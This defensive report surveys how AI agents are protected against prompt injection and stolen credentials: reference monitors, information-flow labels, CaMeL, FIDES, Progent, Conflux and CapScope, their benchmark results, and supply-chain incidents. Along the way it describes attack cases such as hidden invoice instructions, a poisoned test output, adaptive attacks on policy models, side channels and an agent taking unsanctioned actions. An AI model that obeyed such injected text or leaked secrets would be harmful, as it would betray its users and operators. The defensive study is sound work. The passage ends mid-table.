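The **reader** is a model with no tools and no access tokens. The controller gives it one email, web page or file at a time, and it fills in a form with the kind of message (from a fixed list), an order number, a date and a price. The **file component** holds the access token for the drive. It can look up an order and change its delivery date, but it can't connect to the mail server or the web. The **sender** can only send mail. It puts values from the form into fixed templates and writes only to addresses in the company's supplier register.

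Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to check whether the castings supplier has moved its delivery date, correct the schedule and acknowledge the change.

1. The planning model writes the steps before any component opens an email.
2. The controller fetches the supplier's latest message and gives it to the reader, which returns an order number and a new date.
3. The controller checks that the order belongs to that supplier and that the date is a real one within the next year.
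4. The file component changes the date in the schedule and keeps the old one, so that the clerk can reverse the change.
5. The sender tells the supplier that the company has noted the new date.

If the controller gives the reader the invoice with the hidden line, the line may deceive the reader completely. But the form has no field for requesting the price comparison, and the reader can't open the drive.

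The original assistant had 18 paths for data theft. The new one still reads mail, web pages and shared files, but it has only two exits, sent mail and web requests, because no component can create a shared link. The planning model chooses web searches from the clerk's words alone, and the component that sends mail can't read the mailbox or the drive. No private store connects to an exit, so the number of paths is 3 sources × 0 connected stores × 2 exits = 0.

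That zero also requires that the controller never pass the sender a value that came from the company's files or internal mail. A file on the drive may contain both private prices and text written by a hostile supplier, and the reader would see them together. A date within the next year can take 365 values, so two dates could encode any four-digit price.

The clerk also has to send documents, such as the revised drawing for the supplier's Leeds office. The company could add a "document requested" category to the form for emails. The controller would show her the request, she would choose the file and the recipient herself, and the sender would attach that file. This restores the path that the invoice attack used, from mail to the drive to sent mail.

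| Design | Sources | Stores | Exits | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single assistant | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Three components, with fixed templates only | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Three components, with documents the clerk chooses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, through the clerk |

An attacker's remaining option would be to persuade the clerk to pick the price comparison and send it to a supplier. She would probably see only a few such requests a day, which should reduce approval fatigue.

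The count covers only theft. An attacker who controlled the castings supplier's mailbox could still report a false delivery date, and the file component would record it. The check on order numbers would limit the damage to that supplier's orders. No component could edit an account number, so a request to change bank details would go straight to the clerk, who would still have to phone the supplier to confirm it. If she asked for a summary of an email, the controller would show her the reader's summary as plain text, without links or images, but it could be false.

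She would lose some convenience, because messages that didn't fit the form would come back to her. The company would have to write a new form or template whenever her work changed, and the controller would need to keep a reliable record of which email, file or web page each value came from, since several of its checks depend on that.

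## Can tracking where data came from keep untrusted text from authorising actions?

The rebuilt purchasing assistant needs a record of where each value came from, and researchers have built such records into more general systems. These systems label each piece of data and check the labels before the agent acts, so an email that deceives the model can still fail to authorise a payment. They stop nearly all the attacks in some standard tests, but usually complete fewer of the user's own tasks. They also can't distinguish a supplier from a thief using the supplier's mailbox.

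### A check outside the model

The part that checks each action is called a reference monitor. Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force and set three requirements for it, which Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents. The monitor must check every access, attackers must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

In the clerk's assistant, the monitor would sit between the model and the tools and compare each call with a policy. A second language model would make a poor monitor, because an attacker could deceive it too and nobody could verify it. The monitor must also check every access, and some are easy to miss. In the ReLeak attack, Microsoft's background services opened a link in a generated file, so checking Copilot's own tool calls would not have covered that request.

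The monitor also needs a rule for actions that untrusted text has influenced, and Biba's 1977 integrity model supplies one. A program that reads data less trustworthy than itself drops to that data's trust level and can no longer change anything at a higher level. Once the clerk's assistant has read a supplier's email, it is only as trustworthy as that email, so it can't order a payment unless someone trusted endorses the action.

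### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control applies this idea to individual pieces of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label records who could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. The simplest version labels data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. A more precise version lists the specific people instead.

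When an agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, their labels combine as follows:

- writers(*x* and *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)
- readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The result is only as trusted as its least trusted input, and only people who may read every input may read it.

Suppose the castings supplier wrote a quote that only it and the clerk may read, and the clerk and her manager wrote a price comparison that only those two may read. If a model summarises both documents together, the summary has three possible writers and one permitted reader, the clerk. The supplier isn't allowed to receive the summary, even if it mentions only the supplier's own prices. The rule has to be this cautious because the program can't determine which words of the input influenced which words of the output.

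Costa and colleagues describe two checks that use these labels. An integrity check allows a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. A confidentiality check lets the agent send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. A hostile email could still trigger a message despite the confidentiality check, but the message could contain only what its recipients may already read.

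Adding both checks to an ordinary agent makes it much less useful, because reading a single email makes the whole context untrusted and later actions fail the integrity check. When Costa and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% for banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% for workplace chat.

Later designs therefore try to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Two of them, CaMeL and FIDES, do this with Willison's dual-model pattern, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out.

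### CaMeL as an algorithm

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It turns the user's request into a program, which an interpreter, itself ordinary software, then runs. Suppose the clerk types "Send the contract to the address in the supplier's last email". A planning model sees only that sentence and writes something like this:

```
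email    = last_email(sender="castings supplier")
address  = extract(email, "address for the contract")
contract = find_file("castings contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

The interpreter then works through the program.

1. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and its permitted readers. The planning model never sees the text.
2. It gives the email to a model that has no tools, which extracts the address. The address inherits the email's labels.
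3. It fetches the contract and labels it in the same way.
4. Before sending anything, it passes the call and the labels to a policy, which developers write as a Python function. The policy decides whether the call may go ahead.

As with any fixed plan, a hidden instruction in the email can't add a step, but it can still change the value of `address`. CaMeL relies on the labels and the policy to catch that.

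### The contract and the hijacked mailbox

The policy determines whether the contract goes out. In an example policy from Costa and colleagues, the text of a message may depend on untrusted data, but the recipient must come from a trusted source. If all email counts as untrusted, this policy blocks every address that arrives by email, including the supplier's real one. The clerk would have to approve the address or type it herself, which is safe but means she does part of the assistant's job.

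To carry out the request unaided, the assistant needs a policy that trusts some senders. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address with DMARC, a standard that builds on SPF and DKIM. The company could accept a recipient's address if the authenticated castings supplier was the only outside source for it, and if the recipient was allowed to read the contract. The permitted readers might be the company's purchasing staff and the supplier's sales address.

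| Who wrote the address | The address | Writer check | Reader check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger posing as the supplier | The stranger's own | Fails | Fails | The monitor blocks the email |
| The supplier | Its sales address | Passes | Passes | The contract goes out |
| The supplier | Its lawyer's address | Passes | Fails | The clerk must decide |
| A thief in the supplier's mailbox | The sales address | Passes | Passes | The contract goes to a mailbox the thief can read |
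| A thief in the supplier's mailbox | The thief's own | Passes | Fails | The clerk must decide |

Even if the stranger's message completely deceives the model that extracts the address, the stranger fails because the address keeps the stranger's label. The thief gets the same results as the supplier because the label records which mailbox the message came from, and the mailbox is genuine. This follows from how the labels work, not from an experiment. When the clerk has to decide, she would still need to phone the supplier to find out whether an address is the lawyer's or the thief's.

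Fei and colleagues prove a related limit for checkers that see text without knowing who wrote it. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that such a checker accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>L</sub> and *P*<sub>A</sub> are the probability distributions of everything the checker reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the distance is 0.2, a checker that accepts 95% of genuine bank details must accept at least 75% of forged ones. If the forger imitates genuine records perfectly, the distance is 0 and the checker accepts both equally often. Labels can help the checker only if genuine and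 forged records have different labels, and they have the same label when a thief sends the forged details from the supplier's own mailbox.

### FIDES and Progent

CaMeL's planning model writes its whole program before the interpreter reads any mail, which suits the contract request better than a morning of assorted invoices and queries. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the planning model can choose each step after the last one has finished. FIDES leaves trusted data visible to the planning model, but when a tool returns data that would make the context less trusted, it stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

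The planning model can have a model without tools read the variable and answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES adds this form to the answer's label, because it limits how much information an attacker can pass on. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice from eight categories carries three. A policy can allow an action based on such an answer even though an outsider influenced it.

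Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to find meeting requests in her last three emails and add them to her calendar. The planning model checks whether the emails contain a request and receives only the answer "yes". It then has the tool-less model put the date and names into a variable, which it passes to the calendar tool without reading the contents. A hostile email could create a false meeting, but the "yes" gives the planning model no instruction to send a file.

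*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts rules on tool calls instead of labels on data. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. A rule might allow a chat message only if the recipient is Alice. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

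*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The agent's permissions can shrink but can't grow without approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether a change would expand them, so an attacker can't widen the policy unnoticed just by deceiving the language model. The person who gives approval can still make a mistake.

A developer can insert Progent between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL and FIDES replace the part of the agent that plans. But Progent doesn't track where an argument came from. This matters for the contract request because the clerk doesn't include the address, so the first policy might allow email to any recipient. After the agent reads a stranger's message, the policy model might limit the recipient to the stranger's address. The solver would accept this change because the new policy allows fewer calls. If the first policy had allowed no email,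 adding the address would have needed approval.

### Conflux and CapScope

All these systems need someone or something to write new rules. Conflux instead uses the permissions that a company already has on record. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose that an action should go ahead only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to perform it. If *X* is the set of those people, the permitted actions are

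Permitted(*X*) = {*a* : *P*(*u*, *a*) for every *u* in *X*}

where *P*(*u*, *a*) means that person *u* has permission for action *a*. Adding a person to *X* can remove actions from the set but can never add any. An attacker who gets text into the agent's context therefore can't give it new powers.

The castings supplier has no permission to edit the clerk's order schedule, so Conflux would refuse any change influenced by the supplier's email, whether the email was honest, hostile or from a hijacked mailbox. That would stop the thief, but also the clerk's assistant from recording the supplier's real delivery dates. The company could let the supplier change the dates of its own orders, but a thief who hijacked the supplier's mailbox would then have the same permission.

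The order in which an agent reads and acts also matters. If it makes the clerk's corrections to the schedule before it opens the supplier's email, only the clerk has influenced those corrections. Conflux can order the work this way or read a document in a separate branch. Neither method helps when a single action needs information from both people.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents anyone from gaining authority through the agent, provided the system records every influence correctly. The proof doesn't cover messages, such as the email with the contract, which Conflux leaves to separate disclosure rules. They don't claim that the agent stays useful. In their AgentDojo runs, the agent only read data, so they didn't test how well Conflux controls actions.

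CapScope has more experimental evidence, though only for coding agents. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev designed it for agents that hand parts of a job to sub-agents (*Authority Is Not a String*, 2026). Before the agent reads any file, a language model predicts which files and commands the job will need, using only the developer's request and the project's file names. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. Each sub-agent then receives only the permissions for its own part, and the program stores them where the model can't change them.

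In one of their examples, an attacker has tampered with a test so that it prints an official-looking instruction to put a new signing key, known to the attacker, in the source code. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads the instruction but has no permission to edit source files. An agent with one policy for the whole job might well have made the change, because it would need permission to edit the code in order to fix it.

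Bouras and colleagues tested five repair jobs, placing hostile instructions in five kinds of location, such as documentation and test output. The injected action ran in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 with each of three other arrangements, including policies for the whole job. CapScope completed 68 repairs, and the others completed between 68 and 72. This is good evidence that dividing permissions between sub-agents adds protection beyond a single policy, at least for small repairs. However, CapScope doesn't protect secrets, because an agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy data between them. A permitted test command can also run hostile code from the project.

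### What the protection costs

| System and test | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo, with o3 | None with CaMeL, within its threat model | 84% and 77% |
| FIDES on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 152 and 0 | 84% and 50% |
| Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
| CapScope on code repairs | 33–47 and 3 of 75 runs | 68–72 and 68 of 75 runs |

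Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. A company would pay nearly three times as much for the model to do slightly fewer tasks. That may be worth the money for an assistant that can make payments, but not for one that only summarises newsletters.

The completion rates for FIDES are averages over AgentDojo's four environments, in runs without attacks. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent with the same checks. That difference measures how much the hidden variables help, while the fall from 84% to 50% is closer to what a user would notice. With OpenAI's o1 model, the advantage over the basic agent doubled to 16 points, which suggests that some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. Other failures were intentional,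 because many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the integrity check prevents.

FIDES got a perfect score with labels that were right by design, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are correct, but not how often a company would get the labels right. The researchers also removed a few attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes.

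Shi and colleagues obtained Progent's 1.0% attack success rate while automatically approving every proposed increase in permissions, to imitate a careless user. Without later changes, the initial policy reduced attack success to 2.5%, and a careful human reviewer brought it to zero. Only 6% of the policy changes needed approval. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

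Progent also helped models that already resisted most attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. This supports combining training with rules outside the model, since an attack then has to get past both.

In many of these benchmarks' tasks, the user's request fully describes what the agent should do. Wang and colleagues instead tested eight defences on tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, as the clerk's assistant often does. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Defences that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much as the undefended agent, or refused so early that they were useless for complex tasks.

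### Attackers who know the rules

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, and filters had also looked strong against fixed attacks before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Shi and colleagues did try to attack Progent's policy model. They added text that asked it to permit the attacker's tools and ran an automated search for better attacks, but attack success rose only slightly.

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. They used an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a routine step someone had already authorised, to try to get the policy model to allow it.

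| AgentDojo environment | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. The gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey, which would have cancelled any gain from deceiving the policy model. The low figure could therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

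The test was also small, with only the first eight user tasks in each environment and a single attack template, though the researchers ran everything three times and got similar results. The office environment can't be used to judge Progent, because the model ignored the attacks there even without a defence. In the other environments, attacks succeeded on average about 39% of the time without a defence. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded about 6% of the time and the adaptive one about 4%. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, and the study had not been peer-reviewed.

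The drawbacks were much larger than in Shi and colleagues' tests. With the defence, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks under the standard attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A small model that writes its own policies may write bad ones, so the drop in completed tasks would probably be smaller with a stronger model.

Results from later tests are mixed. Fei and colleagues cite AutoDojo, an adaptive evaluation in which defences of this general kind were the most robust. Narisetty and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a benchmark that retested CaMeL and Progent on more open-ended tasks and found problems with the choice of policies and the blocking of legitimate work.

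The least favourable result comes from *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark of agents that run shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. It tested Progent and a simplified gate based on CaMeL with five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each setup. Neither measurably improved security, though a defence inside the model did. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and the model that has no access to tools.

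Shell commands are hard to cover with rules because one tool can do almost anything and its argument is free text. CapScope also had to control them, so it split each command into parts and compared these with a list for that sub-agent. The difference between the two results suggests that how well a monitor outside the model protects an agent depends on the rules it enforces. Nobody has yet tested all these systems against the kind of well-equipped adaptive attacker that Nasr and colleagues used on filters.

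### Leaks without a forbidden message

An agent can reveal a secret through its actions without sending the secret itself. Suppose the clerk's assistant opens the castings supplier's tracking page once for each late order. No request contains private data, so each one passes the check. But the supplier can count the requests and learn how many orders the company considers late.

Security researchers call this an implicit flow, or more broadly a side channel. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two that worked against their own system. One used indirect dependencies of this general kind, and the other used errors. In an error-based attack, a hostile email might make a step fail only if a private price is above $5,000. If the program then stops and the usual acknowledgement never arrives, the attacker learns something about the price.

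Each such leak may reveal only a yes or a no, but an attacker may be able to repeat it. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to find any price below $10,000 to the cent. Repeated failures might make the clerk suspicious long before then. But a supplier bidding for a contract might need only one answer, such as whether a competitor's price is lower.

FIDES blocks secrets from moving directly into a forbidden message, but an observer can still draw conclusions from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues judged a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would in effect ban any tool call with publicly visible results once the agent had used a tool that could read a secret. Under that guarantee, the clerk's assistant couldn't write to a supplier after opening the drive.

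### Wrong labels and wrong policies

The monitor accepts whatever label it receives. If the clerk pastes a supplier's paragraph into her request, most systems treat the paragraph as her own words. If a colleague copies a stranger's text into a new document and the drive lists only the colleague as its author, the record no longer shows that the text came from the stranger. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof assumes that such mislabelling never happens. Narisetty and colleagues also report that FIDES, as deployed, treats data with a missing label as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label creates a vulnerability without seeing any error.

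The summaries that replace earlier turns in long conversations can introduce the same mistake automatically. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 of these summaries in Claude Code and Codex, and every one appeared in the position of a user message. In their rent experiment, a summary carried the false account number into Progent's policy. Progent normally writes its policy once per session, which would avoid the problem, but the agent then completed only 12% of later tasks. When Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, the agent completed 68%, but the policy was exposed to the summary.

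One proposed remedy is to give the agent the summary and the policy writer only the user's original messages. The program adds a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives, and later checks that every message is present, unchanged and in order. If a check fails, the agent may not call any tools. No attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked episodes, and the design also withstood eight adaptive attacks. An attacker may still be able to halt the agent's work, and the tags can't help when the user asks the agent to take a value from an outside document.

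Even with correct labels, somebody has to decide what to allow. In the contract example, that meant choosing who could read the contract. If the list of readers is short, the clerk has to approve the lawyer's address, and many such requests would bring back approval fatigue. If the list included anyone the supplier named, the agent would send the contract to the thief. Conflux uses the company's existing permissions instead of a new list, but those may be years out of date, as with the forgotten folder of salary plans.

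### Harm that breaks no rule

Checks on actions do little to stop a model from producing false text. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model without tools write an empty summary. FIDES could still send that summary to the right person, because the user had asked for it to be sent. A stricter policy could also require the content of every message to be trusted, but then the assistant could never forward a summary of an outsider's email. CaMeL's stated goals exclude this kind of harm.

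A bad decision can also pass every check. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tests, the user asked for the password to be changed if the account showed a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions from the model because outsiders could write them, but left the amounts and dates visible. The model treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The monitor allowed the change because the model had used only trusted data.

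Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to prefer the attacker's product. Suppose the clerk asks her assistant to compare five quotes and order from the best supplier. The policy must allow orders from any of the five, so a supplier whose quote misleads the model can win the order through a permitted call. The map-reduce pattern would at least keep the sales text out of the comparison.

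## What limits the damage when a vendor, package or credential is already compromised?

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent check the tool calls that the clerk's assistant tries to make. They don't check a thief who uses a vendor's stolen token to connect directly to the clerk's mail server, because that connection involves no tool call.

Malicious code on the assistant's own machine can interfere with the monitor itself. According to Okta's *LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the LiteLLM stealer of 24 March 2026 could run every time Python started. If the monitor is a Python program on the same machine, the attacker's code starts first and can copy the tokens or change the monitor's rules. The monitor then no longer meets Anderson's requirement that attackers can't tamper with it.

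The company can still limit what a stolen credential gives access to, how long it works and where stolen data can be sent. It can also shorten the time before somebody notices the compromise.

### Fewer approvals, for less access

A vendor's token is easiest to limit when an employee first approves the application. An administrator can require central approval before any employee connects a new application. If Vercel's Google Workspace had required this, an unapproved Context.ai tool would have had no token for the employee's account. Narrower permissions would also have helped, because a token that could read only a few chosen documents would have given the thief those documents but not the employee's mail.

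Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) recommends treating every approved OAuth application as a vendor, with an initial review, periodic renewal and monitoring for unusual use, because OAuth tokens work without the user's password, remain valid after a password change, and are rarely reviewed again.

A review would have helped less with Salesloft's Drift, an established product with an ordinary reason for its access. Reviewers can judge the access a vendor requests, but they can't predict whether the vendor will later be breached. Some jobs also need broad access. The clerk's assistant has to read and send mail, so its token will always be worth stealing.

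### Tokens that expire

OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), describes how to tie a credential to a single task. The clerk's request creates a task token that records who asked, which agent is running and what the task allows. The agent exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. To correct a delivery date, the agent might get access to the order schedule for ten minutes, but not to mail.

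Two attacks in May 2026 show the benefits and limits of short-lived credentials. On 19 May, someone uploaded malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package directly to PyPI. The project kept a reusable publishing token in GitHub's secrets store, and StepSecurity concluded that the attacker had probably stolen a token like it or taken over a maintainer's account. The project didn't use PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which gives the build system a short-lived token for each release. StepSecurity says Trusted Publishing would have prevented direct uploads with a token from outside the build system.

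Eight days earlier, however, attackers had taken short-lived identity tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines and used them to compromise packages from TanStack, UiPath and Mistral AI, according to Pellera (2026), a technology vendor. Expiry protects against someone finding a copy of a token later, but an attacker whose code is running on the machine can use the token immediately. The agent in Microsoft's example took only five minutes to find a key and steal data, so a token that lasts an hour would have given it enough time.

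Short-lived access tokens also do little to limit a breach at a vendor whose software accesses users' accounts while they are away. Such a vendor usually holds refresh tokens, and a thief who copies one (along with any application credentials the provider requires) can keep getting new access tokens until someone revokes the refresh token.

One way to limit the damage is to make a copied token useless by itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends that agents supply a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. A thief who copied the token but not the key needed for the proof couldn't open the mailbox, but the thief may have both if the vendor kept them on the same server.

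### A broker that holds the credentials

A credential broker is a separate service that stores the mailbox token. In the strictest arrangement, the assistant sends the broker a request to fetch or send an email, and the broker attaches the token and contacts the mail server. The assistant never holds the token, so neither a deceived model nor malware searching the assistant's machine, such as the stealer in agent-framework, can copy it from there.

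The malware could still use the broker to do anything the assistant was allowed to do, but only while the malware was running. Every request would go through the broker, where the company could log it, and the company could end the access by blocking that machine from the broker.

Many brokers are less strict and hand out short-lived tokens. OpenAI warns that shutting down such a broker prevents new tokens but doesn't cancel those already issued. A broker also gathers credentials in one place, so it can attract attackers, as OpenCode's Console and LiteLLM gateways did. A small company may be safer with a broker run by a specialist, but it then depends on one more vendor.

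### Secrets that nobody can read back

The Vercel breach is the best test of storing secrets so that people can use them but not read them. According to Trend Micro, the intruder does not appear to have gained access to the variables that customers had marked "sensitive".

The protection was off by default, so developers had to remember to turn it on for each environment variable that held a secret. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500.

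Vercel has since replaced the switch, and a developer who adds a variable now has to label it "Config" or "Secret", as Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* explains. Team members can replace a secret but can't view it after saving it. This design is better because a developer can no longer end up with the weaker option just by forgetting to choose, though they can still label a password "Config".

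The customer's running application can still read the secret, because it needs the password to log in to its database, so a malicious package inside that application can read it too. The setting protects against an intruder in Vercel's management systems but not against a compromise like agent-framework's.

### Pinned versions and internal mirrors

A developer pins a package by naming the exact version to install, so a new release doesn't arrive automatically. A company can extend this to all its machines by having them install from an internal mirror instead of from PyPI. The mirror is a private copy of the package index that contains only approved versions.

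Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a mirror should be the first step after the agent-framework attack. PyPI removed both malicious versions of the framework within about half an hour and the two malicious LiteLLM releases within a few hours, so a mirror that waited three days before accepting any new version would have kept them all out.

Waiting before installing an update helps only if somebody else discovers the problem first. Some attackers build trust before they add malicious code, as postmark-mcp's developer did. Pellera reports that the group Famous Chollima spent seven months building trust in its packages before getting malware into a cryptocurrency trading agent. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the company needs a way to let urgent ones through.

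Pinning can also preserve an attack. A developer who set up the assistant on 24 March and pinned LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have kept the stealer. A mirror that had copied that version could keep supplying it after PyPI removed the original. When a package turns out to be malicious, someone has to delete it from the mirror and change the pin, which for agent-framework means going back to version 1.26.0.

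To do that quickly, the company has to know where it uses the package. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a list of approved tools and versions. They also refer buyers to 2025 guidance from America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on the minimum elements of a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product. With a bill of materials, the clerk's company could check in minutes whether its assistant contains agent-framework.

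Pinning a version or keeping a mirrored copy can't stop a hosted tool from changing. OpenAI recommends blocking any new action or destination that a connector gains after approval until the connector's owner inside the company has reviewed it. If the tracking tool gained a feature for editing orders, the assistant couldn't use it until after that review. But if the freight company's server began storing order numbers for a thief while its description and replies stayed the same, the clerk's company would see no change.

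### Disposable machines and closed networks

Malware can also steal secrets that arrive on a machine after the infection. If the company deletes each build machine after one job and creates the next from a clean image, the malware is deleted with the machine and can reach only that job's secrets. The machine's permissions still matter. Paulsen called a build system that can request cloud tokens "itself a credential", and a new machine with the same permissions can request the same tokens.

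The agent-framework stealer sent everything it found in one request, so deletion would have come too late to stop it. An outbound allowlist, which blocks connections to any address not on the list, could have stopped that request. Unless the company had listed webhook.site, the credentials would have stayed on the machine. Lockdown Mode applies a similar idea to ChatGPT's browsing.

A list of approved addresses has to include the services the machine needs, and attackers can use those too. A build machine usually needs GitHub, where the attackers in the May campaign used stolen tokens to create more than 2,200 public repositories, according to Pellera. Anything a program writes to such a repository leaves through an approved address. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore suggests proxies that can distinguish between actions within a service as an alternative to plain lists,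 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Such a proxy could let the machine download code from GitHub but refuse to create a repository.

For the clerk's assistant, the list could contain the mail server, the drive, the model provider and the freight company. The list would prevent free browsing, so web searches would have to go through a separate component like the one in the three-part design. It also has no effect on a vendor's servers, where a thief can use a stolen token without touching the company's network.

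### A separate identity for each agent

If the assistant works under the clerk's own account, the drive's log records its actions as hers. The company then can't easily tell which of them opened the price comparison. If it suspends the account to stop the assistant, the clerk can't work either.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity with its own keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and refusing any agent or key that isn't on it. The company should also regularly compare the register with the agents that are running. A separate identity lets an administrator cut off the assistant in one step without anyone else losing access.

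Giving an agent its own identity doesn't prevent attackers from misusing it. The agencies describe an imaginary procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent performed every action. A separate identity would help investigators only after something else made them suspicious.

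Many AI tools also never appear on a company's register. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) reports that only about 282 (22%) of roughly 1,280 outside products with built-in AI in the environments studied used the company's single sign-on, its central login system. The article promotes the security company Reco, and a product outside the central login doesn't necessarily hold sensitive data. Still, a register based only on login records would probably miss most of these products.

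### Logs and revocation

Security staff often respond to a breach by rotating secrets, which means replacing them. Rotation helps only if the old secrets stop working and the attacker can't read the new ones.

In March 2026 Aqua, the company behind the security scanner Trivy, rotated its credentials after an intrusion but missed some. Vectra AI's *The credentials were rotated. They still worked* recounts that a token seen in early March reappeared in malicious activity on 19 March. Three days later an unsuspected service account touched 43 repositories in another organisation. The security company CloudSEK estimated that an automation token remained usable for about 20 days after the rotation, though this is a reconstruction rather than a forensic finding. CloudSEK also inferred that issuing the replacement secrets one at a time may have handed them to the attacker, if a surviving account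 could read them.

It is safer to cut off every account that might be compromised before storing any new secret where one of them could read it. Microsoft may have faced a related problem with durabletask. The account used to plant files in its repository in June had been compromised earlier, according to StepSecurity.

Rotating stored secrets also doesn't cancel identity tokens that malware like agent-framework's has obtained from a cloud service. Help Net Security reports that StepSecurity told victims of that attack to review which machines may request tokens and what those tokens allow. Removing a permission can make a token useless before it expires, if the service checks permissions on each request. The joint guidance recommends checking on each request because a system that checks only at start-up may keep relying on a decision that is no longer right.

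OpenAI also distinguishes between stopping an agent and revoking its access. Ending a task doesn't cancel a token that another service has received, and work already under way can continue after a token is cancelled. A company using agents needs to be able to do both, and OpenAI recommends practising before giving an agent broad autonomy.

Deleting a project doesn't disable its secrets. Vercel told customers to rotate secrets before deleting a project, because a stolen database password still works after the website that used it is deleted.

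Logs help investigators identify which secrets may have been exposed. When Vercel widened the search of its records, it found a few more accounts that the April attackers had compromised, and a few others with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated. According to Trend Micro, Google Workspace keeps OAuth logs for six months by default on many subscriptions, so if an intrusion lasts longer, the record of how it began could be gone. The joint guidance also recommends that agents have no write access to logs, since a compromised agent could otherwise delete the evidence of what it did.

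A warning from a third party may arrive before the vendor announces a breach. One Vercel customer said that OpenAI told him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed its breach, that a key he had stored only at Vercel had leaked. This is one person's account and doesn't prove that Vercel knew by then. But investigating such an alert takes little effort, and cancelling the key does less harm than waiting for an explanation.

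### What the official guidance asks for

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, and is still preparing formal guidance. OpenAI published its guide the same month.

| | Joint guidance, May 2026 | NCSC, August 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
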